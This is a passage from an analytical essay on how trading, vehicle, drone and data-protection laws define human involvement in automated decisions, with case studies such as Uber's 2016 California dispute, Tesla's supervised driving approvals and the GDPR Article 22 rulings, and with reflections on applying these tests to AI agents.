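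- Automatic controls must stop orders that are unusually large or outside set price limits. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- A kill switch must allow the firm to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue.
- The trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
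- Each year the firm must assess its own compliance and stress-test its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

A firm that peaked at 3 million messages must therefore test its systems with 6 million. ESMA accepts that a doubled volume of trades is harder to simulate, because the test has to follow orders from generation to post-trade processing. For that test, ESMA asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

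Human involvement reduces the duties in one situation. The European Commission does not apply the testing requirements to algorithms that only make investment decisions, if people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. A person's approval would not be enough if software then sent the order to the market.

Elsewhere the rules give little weight to a trader's consent. Firms must have "hard blocks", automatic limits that stop an order, and ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if the trader or trading desk can override it. A trader may dismiss a "soft block", a warning, but ESMA recommends requiring an active step such as re-entering the order's terms, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning without looking at it.

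The monitoring duty also requires every firm covered by the rules to have people watching its algorithms. Complying does not take the firm outside the definition, because those people do not set the parameters.

### How well the test works

A trigger based on who sets an order's parameters is easier to apply and harder to evade than one based on "meaningful oversight". A firm can usually tell from the design of its software, before it starts trading, whether the rules apply. An inspector can check the firm's answer against the code and order records without judging how attentive the traders were. Hiring someone to click "approve" does not take the firm outside the definition. To get outside it, the firm must let people set the parameters of its orders, which generally removes the risk the rules address. A firm might try to get around this by having people copy an algorithm's figures by hand,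 but that would severely limit how many orders it could send.

Firms still make the initial classification themselves, and ESMA is concerned that they may under-report their systems without a common understanding of what an algorithm is. ESMA found in 2021 that typically between 42% and 60% of members on the largest venues had notified the venue's regulator that they traded algorithmically, compared with less than 10% on some regional exchanges. The figures do not show how many of the remaining members traded by hand and how many had interpreted the definition differently.

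The test's main weakness is its breadth. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that it could cover seemingly basic order processing even where a human must authorise the orders. ESMA describes professional trading without computer algorithms as "an exception nowadays" and thinks that firms authorised to trade on their own account are most likely covered, but gives no figures. CMS objects that many investment firms are not directly connected to trading venues, which is where the duties apply.

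Older data suggest that the use of algorithms varied by market. In figures that trading venues supplied to ESMA for 2018 and 2019, high-frequency trading alone accounted for around 60% of share trading by volume, but around 70% of derivatives trading was non-algorithmic at the end of 2019. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until 2019, when the algorithmic share rose abruptly, reaching around 80% in the third quarter.

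If ESMA is right about trading today, the definition no longer separates a bank whose traders examine every order from a firm whose servers trade unattended. The bank's duties may still be lighter, because the detailed rules take account of the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's business.

Industry has argued for giving such checks more weight. In its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper*, the International Capital Market Association opposed extending the rules to bond trading outside trading venues, partly because a human usually has some role in creating the price. That is a reason to think some algorithmic trading is less dangerous, but it does not show that the person would catch an error. A trader approving orders may miss a price that is only slightly wrong or an order that a program has sent twice.

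The boundary of the definition also matters less than it did, because some of the most useful safeguards no longer depend much on whether a firm falls inside it. ESMA expects firms that trade without algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders under the general organisational rules for investment firms. It regards algorithmic traders' pre-trade controls as best practice for these firms too. This is sensible, since people can easily make mistakes when entering orders by hand, such as typing an extra zero.

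### Whether "limited or no human intervention" still does any work

Removing these words would not change the result in any of the four cases. If an algorithm sets a parameter other than the venue, Article 18 treats human intervention as limited, and if no algorithm sets one, the trading is outside the definition anyway. The words might help where a person and a program set a parameter together, for instance when the trader changes a suggested price of €20.10 to €20.00, but asking who "determined" the price would resolve that case just as well. The words probably serve only to indicate the legislature's concern and to give a firm that contests ESMA's reading something to cite in court.

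Human approval could matter more under MiFID II's separate definition of high-frequency trading, which requires, among other things, that the system determine orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". A trader who approves each order intervenes in individual orders, so the firm could argue that it falls outside this stricter category. A firm that trades its own money using high-frequency techniques loses an exemption from needing a licence.

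In practice, however, the argument hardly matters because of the other conditions. To count as a high-frequency trader, a firm must also use infrastructure built for speed and send messages (orders, quotes and cancellations) at a high rate. The European Commission set that rate at an average of at least two messages per second in a single instrument, or four per second across a venue. Two per second comes to about 61,000 messages in a trading day of eight and a half hours, far more than a person could review. The threshold therefore excludes almost any firm where a human approves each order, and a regulator can check it by counting messages. The Commission preferred fixed numbers because they let firms and authorities assess trading activity with legal certainty.

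### What a parameter would be for an AI agent

The test suits trading because orders have much the same few terms everywhere, so the legislature could refer to them as a group and exclude the choice of venue. AI agents take many kinds of action, and only some resemble an order. A payment does, because it has a payee, an amount and a date. For an agent that pays suppliers, asking who set the payee and the amount is about as workable as asking who set the price in a share order. On ESMA's approach, an accounts clerk's approval of each payment would not change the answer.

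It is harder to decide what counts as a parameter of an email. If the text is a parameter, an assistant that drafts a reply for a manager to read and send is like an algorithm that prices an order for approval, and the duties would cover a great deal of ordinary office work. If the text isn't a parameter, the duties would miss an agent that writes a false profit warning and sends it to a list of investors chosen by a person. The same question arises for a change to a computer program, which may contain thousands of choices, including one that deletes a customer database.

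MiFID II counts whether to place an order as a parameter. By analogy, an agent sets a parameter whenever it decides to search a file, call a tool or contact someone. Agents make such decisions constantly, so the trading test, if applied literally, would cover every agent, even one that a person supervised closely.

Article 18 also refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters". "Parameters" here seems to mean the rules a system follows, and a language model working from a general instruction does not obviously follow any. In trading this may not matter much yet. ESMA describes firms that use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. That software makes decisions by preset rules, so Article 18 applies to it. An agent that makes payments directly may have no such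 software between it and the bank, so a legislature that borrowed Article 18 would do better to leave out "according to pre-determined parameters".

A workable version for agents would have to name the parameters for each type of action. These could include the payee and amount of a payment, who gets access to which computer systems, and whether to delete or publish a file. The statute could disregard minor choices, as MiFID II disregards the choice of venue. A company could apply such a list in advance, and adding a token approver would not help it avoid the duties. But someone would have to extend the list as agents gained new abilities, and the list would not distinguish an agent whose every action a competent person checks from one that nobody watches.

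## Deciding whether monitoring counts: cars and drones

The person behind the wheel of an automated car usually only monitors it and takes over if something goes wrong, unlike a trader who approves orders. A law that sets duties by the degree of human involvement therefore has to specify whether monitoring counts as involvement, and what happens when the person stops monitoring. In December 2016, California's statute was unclear enough on this point that Uber carried passengers for a week under its own interpretation.

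### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in a handful of Volvos that could steer, brake and change lanes by themselves, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. California required a permit to test "autonomous vehicles" on public roads, and Uber did not have one. The permit was easy to get. Pritchard and Liedtke (2016), in *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, report that an applicant paid $150, showed proof of insurance and agreed that a human driver could take control. Permit holders then faced the heavier burden of reporting every crash and every time a person took over, and the reports were public.

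The statute, as reproduced by LegiScan, defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excluded cars whose driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, could not do this.

Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving programme, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the company's Volvos could not drive without monitoring and so fell outside the definition. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of people in the area drove without a permit, and said the state had not explained how Uber's technology differed. He added that trained operators were watching the cars at all times, which made them "no different than any other car on the road".

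The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied within hours, in a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016). The DMV quoted Uber's own announcement of "state-of-the-art self-driving technology" and inferred that Uber meant to test that technology. It explained that permits are meant to ensure that companies have insurance and trained test drivers, and that they report collisions and failures that made the driver take over, but it hardly discussed the wording of the definition. Twenty companies already held permits, covering 130 vehicles and more than 480 test drivers.

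The best argument against Uber's reading is that the permit rules themselves required those drivers. If having a human who could take control put a car outside the definition, a company could escape the permit requirement by doing what the rules required. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had followed the drafting in 2012, told Pritchard and Liedtke that a lawyer could argue Uber was reading the letter of the law correctly. But he said the drafters had envisioned testing permits as a "gateway" to putting self-driving cars on the road, and he recalled people discussing in 2012 the possibility that a company would one day make Uber's argument.

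Uber's reading also had the perverse effect of giving a prototype a stronger claim to exemption the worse it drove. Witnesses recorded Uber's cars failing to stop at red lights, and *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reports that Uber cited one such incident to illustrate why the cars needed constant monitoring, and therefore no permit.

California got Uber's cars off its roads without a court ruling on what "capability" or "monitoring" meant in the definition. On 16 December, two lawyers in the Attorney General's office threatened to seek an injunction (Neri and Tigno, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016), and Uber said the same day that its cars would stay on the road. On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. It said the registrations did not properly mark the cars as test vehicles, according to a press release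 reproduced in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016). Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. By March 2017, it had decided to apply for the California permit after all, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

### What a car can do and how someone uses it

Uber's statement claimed both that the Volvos could not drive without monitoring and that trained operators were watching them. The first claim concerns the cars' capability, which stays the same from one trip to the next, while the second concerns their use, which can change whenever an operator looks at a phone. The statute was about capability, so the second claim was strictly irrelevant.

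The first claim depends on what "capable of driving" means. With nobody watching, one of Uber's Volvos would have kept driving until it met something it could not handle. If bare movement is enough, the Volvo was autonomous, but so perhaps was an ordinary car with cruise control and lane keeping, which can also follow a motorway for a while with nobody watching. If the car must drive safely, neither was autonomous. Neither reading separates a prototype from Autopilot, so Levandowski's complaint about unequal treatment had some merit. Uber differed in that it was developing a car that would eventually need no driver, but the definition did not mention a developer's aims.

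The DMV had begun to revise the wording before Uber's launch. In a September 2016 draft, it proposed covering any vehicle with the relevant capability "whether or not the technology is engaged" and tied the definition to an engineering standard (California DMV, 2016). A later text defined a test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but "requires" continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator (California DMV, 2020). Uber had claimed an exemption because its cars needed supervision, but that need was now part of the definition of a vehicle the rules covered.

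The 2026 rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* state more bluntly that the presence of a person who monitors the vehicle and can take over "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. An autonomous vehicle now includes one "designed with the goal" of driving itself, so a prototype that still runs red lights is covered because of what its developer is trying to build. The preceding sentence keeps the old phrase about being capable of operating without monitoring, and a lawyer could still base an argument on it, though the case would be much weaker than Uber's.

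### The levels of driving automation

The engineering standard is J3016, published by SAE International, a professional body for engineers. It divides driving automation into six levels according to how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs. The task covers the driver's moment-by-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

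| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and reacts to hazards |
| 3 | Performs the whole task in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
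| 4 | Performs the whole task in certain conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Need not be ready to take over |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Need not be ready to take over |

The job of watching the road passes from the person to the system between Levels 2 and 3. California's rules on autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so in practice the trigger is that the vehicle doesn't need a human monitor.

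Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, and there is no test that a car must pass to reach Level 3. The standard also covers prototypes, so a feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Uber could not have used the standard to call its Volvos Level 2 merely because an employee was watching.

A manufacturer can still influence a feature's level through design. If it tells buyers to watch the road and builds the car to require it, the feature is Level 2 however well it drives. But California's DMV may make its own judgment of a vehicle's level from "any relevant information", including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources.

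### The UK's definition, clause by clause

Under section 1(5) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle in Great Britain travels "autonomously" when two conditions both hold.

The first condition is that the vehicle "is being controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle". Control here means control of the vehicle's motion. Someone who steers a car over a video link is an individual controlling it, so remote driving does not qualify. A passenger who types in an address is not controlling it. According to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the equipment may be outside the vehicle, for instance in connected infrastructure.

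The second condition is that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The condition fails if someone watches either one for that purpose, from any location. A passenger looking out of the window is not preparing to intervene. Someone in a control room who would send a tow truck to a stranded car is prepared to intervene, but not immediately and not in the driving. If the same person sits in front of live video with a brake control, the car is no longer travelling autonomously. It is less clear what happens if the person can only tell the car to pull over at the next safe place, because the Act does not define "immediate".

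Taken alone, section 1(5) describes what is happening at a given moment, so it would give odd results as a trigger. A good self-driving car would not count as travelling autonomously while a nervous owner kept watching it, but an unreliable prototype would become an autonomous vehicle if its test driver stopped watching.

The Act avoids this by testing whether a vehicle is capable of meeting the description. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using some feature and it can do so "safely and legally". The nervous owner's car passes because it could travel safely if the owner looked away, but the prototype fails. According to the official notes, a vehicle is not capable of travelling autonomously if a person must monitor it to keep it safe or legal. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which ministers must assess against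 published principles aimed at ensuring that vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The assessment also depends on place and conditions, so a car may pass on motorways in daylight but fail in towns.

The phrase "safely and legally" in the British test sets the standard that California's 2012 definition lacked. It would have settled the argument over Uber's Volvos in Uber's favour, because the cars could not travel safely without someone watching them. Uber wanted its cars to fall outside California's definition because meeting it brought duties, whereas a British manufacturer wants its car to pass the test because the government can authorise it as self-driving only if it does. This gives the manufacturer a reason to exaggerate what the car can do, but the government assesses the car before authorising it.

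Once a car is authorised, the Act gives its "user-in-charge" immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives, and makes the company behind the authorisation responsible instead. A user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is engaged. Monitoring is not part of this definition, as quoted in *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025), so someone who watches the road out of habit is still a user-in-charge and keeps the immunity.

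The user-in-charge may still have to take over. Some cars can issue a "transition demand", a warning that the person must take control by the end of a set period. If a car can do this, the person must be able to perceive the warning and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that period, and must deal safely with a failure to respond. The person's immunity ends when the period ends. The person must therefore respond to a warning but need not notice hazards unprompted, which is far more realistic to expect of someone who may be reading a book.

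Cars that need no user-in-charge, such as an airport shuttle that drives itself for the whole journey, will have a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. This is human oversight in the ordinary sense, but the cars still meet the test in section 1(5) as long as the operator's staff are not standing by to intervene immediately in the driving.

None of these provisions had taken effect by 12 June 2026, when the official text still marked the whole of Part 1, including section 1, as prospective. Wright and colleagues explain that only Part 7, on general matters, came into force when the Act passed in May 2024, and that the government plans to implement the scheme in 2027. The definition has therefore not yet been tested in a dispute like Uber's.

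### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. It can handle city streets, motorways and parking, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible for the car. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes it as Level 2 and reports one San Francisco driver's estimate that he relied on it about 95% of the time. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers about what the software could do, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026).

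Tesla used to check on drivers by requiring them to apply some force to the steering wheel. It now relies on a camera inside the car to judge whether the driver is watching the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved a European version of the system in April 2026, says that sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are available to take the wheel. The driver need not hold it. If the driver remains inattentive after a series of warnings, the car temporarily disables the system.

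This improves on a rule that assumes someone is watching, because it produces evidence about oversight during each trip and makes ignoring the road inconvenient. But a camera can show where a driver is looking, not whether the driver has understood that the car is about to run a red light. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked RDW how the system treats a driver who is holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months.

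Even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene. Osmonbekov reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation in 2025 after cars using the system ran red lights. It initially identified six crashes, four of them with injuries. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had any warning, or "adequate time" to respond or to supervise safely. If they did not, they were monitoring in the legal sense but could not have prevented the crashes by doing so.

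Tesla still has some safety duties when the driver is responsible. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021, covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a manufacturer had to report certain serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment, if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the driver was paying attention. A company can read the system's status from the car's data, and a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last second. Levels 3 to 5 carry wider reporting duties, including for minor crashes, so the classification still matters, but less than it did for Uber's permit.

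### The European vote

European rules require approval before a car goes on sale, and Tesla's approval is conditional on the driver supervising the car. Electrek (2026) reports that the Dutch approval rests on UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, and on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law for features that existing rules do not accommodate. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the car as "not self-driving". It says it spent more than 18 months on the assessment and did over 1,000 test runs of its own, and it has made Tesla report monthly instead of annually.

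RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, says that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". It does not say which incidents count as relevant. The distance is also too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so one would expect about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

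The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but nearly a dozen other countries have since recognised it. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The deciding committee met twice without voting, and The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission then postponed the next meeting to 15 December 2026. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a rejection would invalidate the national approvals already granted.

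France, which had been one of the leading critics, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring, reduced how far drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name fits the legal category better, and the stricter monitoring makes the product fit that category better in practice, but neither changes who is responsible for noticing a hazard.

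### What an inattentive supervisor is worth

Uber expanded its test programme in Arizona after moving its first cars there, and on the night of 18 March 2018 one of its Volvos killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when the car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. A test driver was sitting behind the wheel, as Uber had promised California's regulators.

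The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not determine that she was crossing the car's path. When it recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a feature designed to prevent false alarms suppressed braking for a second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

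The design relied on the driver to respond in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings.

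Under Levandowski's 2016 argument, this car counted as monitored because it had a trained operator who could take control at any moment, and its software was not good enough to drive without one. Both things were still true while the operator was watching television. A trigger that exempts systems because they need human monitoring gives the most relief to those that are most dangerous when the monitoring fails.

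California's permit might not have prevented the crash, since it too relied on a test driver. But it would have required Uber to train that driver and to report each time a driver had to take over, which might have shown regulators how often the software needed human intervention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

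### What studies of drivers have found

The Tempe driver was unusually distracted, but inattention is a normal response to a system that rarely needs help. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month each. Half of them drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the change occurred within the same drivers, so it is hard to attribute to careless people choosing automated cars.

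Attention warnings help only up to a point, because drivers adapt to them. In a study that IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, which stopped the warnings from escalating. IIHS found that drivers learned the pattern of the warnings and fitted other activities around it, so responding to a warning did not necessarily mean they were watching the road. The study concerned the older wheel-based method. A camera should be harder to satisfy with a nudge, but drivers may adapt to that too.

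People are also slow to take over when they aren't expecting it. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. Herzberg was visible to the car's sensors for 5.6 seconds. An engineer at Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor, told WardsAuto that drivers using Tesla's system have difficulty coming back "into the loop" after long periods of reduced engagement.

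The better an automated car drives, the less practice its supervisor gets at correcting it and the less reason they have to pay attention. Legal categories do not reflect this. The driver of a Level 2 car is legally in charge whether the car makes a mistake every ten miles or every ten thousand, but is much less likely to be ready to intervene in the second case. The second car may still be safer overall because it makes so few mistakes. ETSC says that available research offers no convincing evidence that assisted driving is safer than the crash-avoidance technology already mandatory in Europe. It also cites a March 2026 NTSB finding that drivers' overreliance on an assisted driving system contributed to two fatal crashes.

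Researchers would have to measure separately whether reviewers of other kinds of automated decisions lose attention in the same way. Supervision should work relatively well in driving, because the supervisor is also in physical danger and so has a reason to pay attention.

### Drones: able to intervene

By contrast, the EU's drone rules, in Implementing Regulation 2019/947, define an autonomous operation as one in which a drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that follows a programmed route while a pilot watches, ready to change its course, is flying automatically but not autonomously. The EU's aviation regulation similarly describes a remote pilot as someone who either flies the drone by hand or monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene" at any time.

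The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not allow autonomous operations in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. An operator that removes the pilot's ability to intervene must therefore apply for permission. The agency's guidance makes an exception for accidents, so a drone that loses its radio link and flies home by itself is not treated as operating autonomously.

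An inspector can largely determine whether a pilot is able to redirect a drone by checking for a working control link and a command that changes its course. The operator knows the answer before take-off, and nobody has to assess the pilot's attention. But the test is unclear when a pilot has fallen asleep beside a working controller. If "able" refers only to the equipment, the flight is not autonomous. If it also refers to the pilot, their attention matters and the test loses its main advantage. A pilot responsible for 20 drones raises a similar problem because they can redirect any one of them but not all of them at once.

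Suppose a prototype car designed for Level 4 is on a public road with a test driver. The tests for whether monitoring counts give different results, and only one result changes when the driver starts watching a video.

| Test | Driver watches the road | Driver watches a video |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| California's 2026 rules | Autonomous vehicle | Autonomous vehicle |
| UK section 1(5), taken alone | Not travelling autonomously | Travelling autonomously |
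| EU drone definition, by analogy | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, if "able" refers to the equipment |

The UK clause tracks the danger at any given moment most closely, which makes it the hardest to apply in advance. California's rules give a company a stable answer but ignore good supervision entirely. That makes sense for a prototype, since regulators want to examine how it is supervised anyway.

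For AI agents, the drone definition would be the easiest of the four to satisfy. Almost any company can give an employee a stop button, and the operator would then count as able to intervene. The pilot of a drone crossing a field usually has a few seconds to use the controls, but an agent can delete a customer database before a person can read the first line of its log. A legislature that borrowed the definition would therefore need to add that the person must be able to intervene before the harm is done.

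## Deciding how much a person must contribute: automated decisions about people

Laws on automated decisions about people usually require someone to contribute to the decision itself, whereas the EU's drone rules only require that a pilot be able to intervene. These laws protect individuals' rights more than physical safety, but they have produced the most litigation over what human involvement means, probably because a person who is denied a loan or loses their livelihood has good reason to sue.

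The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

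An organisation cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee press a button. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that literal reading of "solely" in guidelines they finalised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring human involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, for example, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

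The Dutch Data Protection Authority went into more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that drew on the guidelines, research, court decisions and its own staff's experience. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. For example, a loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot discover that the applicant started a better-paid job last week.

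### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

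The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment does not specify how much a loan officer must do. Because the CJEU treated the score as the decision, the question became whether a human took part in SCHUFA's scoring, and nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. To change the score's status, a bank therefore has to give it less weight, not just employ more loan officers.

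How much less is unclear, because the CJEU set no percentage. An academic comment in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of the 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a certain level. Its staff may be simply following the score, or they may have examined every file and agreed with the score in 980 cases. Because the refusal rate would be the same either way, it shows that the score predicts the bank's decision but not that the score determines it.

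The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its clients use the score. The same score counts as a decision if a bank refuses nearly everyone who scores low, but not if the bank treats it as a minor factor. SCHUFA cannot tell from its own software how a bank uses the score. It could make clients promise not to rely heavily on it, but would have trouble checking that they comply. A company that sells an AI agent to thousands of businesses would have the same difficulty.

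### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had sued over automated decisions and lack of access to information about them. In March 2021, the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, but it accepted Uber's claim that people had decided to close the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

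Four of those drivers appealed. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber relied on. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then confirmed fraud or ruled it out. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to analyse facts beyond the software's findings before deciding. The protocols therefore required much more than a token review.

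On 4 April 2023 the appeal court nevertheless decided that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court regarded the reviews as only a symbolic act. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account, which made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

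Uber's failure to show what the reviewers had contributed was enough for the court, which did not need to find that they had clicked without reading. An interview is useful evidence because it leaves a record and can give the reviewer information that the software lacks. But it is an imperfect measure of contribution, since a reviewer can ignore the answers, and a colleague who spends an hour on a driver's trip records may contribute more without speaking to anyone. If courts rely heavily on interviews, companies will have a reason to hold short ones.

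The court also limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed had a weaker claim to an explanation than the three it had not contacted. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and notes that the Austrian regulator took a broader view in 2020. A driver who has had a proper review may still want to know why the software suspected fraud.

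The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber almost EUR 825 million under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the CNIL, the French regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

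Uber has appealed. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the regulator's account of the facts is right, this case is easier than the one in 2023, because there was no reviewer's work to assess.

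The fine bears on when a review must take place. Uber says it did not permanently close an account for fraud without human review. But the regulator treated the temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, and the driver had already lost income by the time of any later review. This fits Baum and Laux's distinction between approving an action and correcting it after it takes effect.

### The UK's "no meaningful human involvement"

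The UK has put the idea behind the European guidelines into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". These provisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

The phrase resembles the one in California's SB 53 but is more precise about timing. A human must be involved in taking the decision, so a later appeal to a human does not count. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone). Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

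In its guidance on AI, written before the Act, the UK regulator expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and to consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. These requirements are close to the European guidelines, so the new wording probably changes little for a company with a nominal reviewer.

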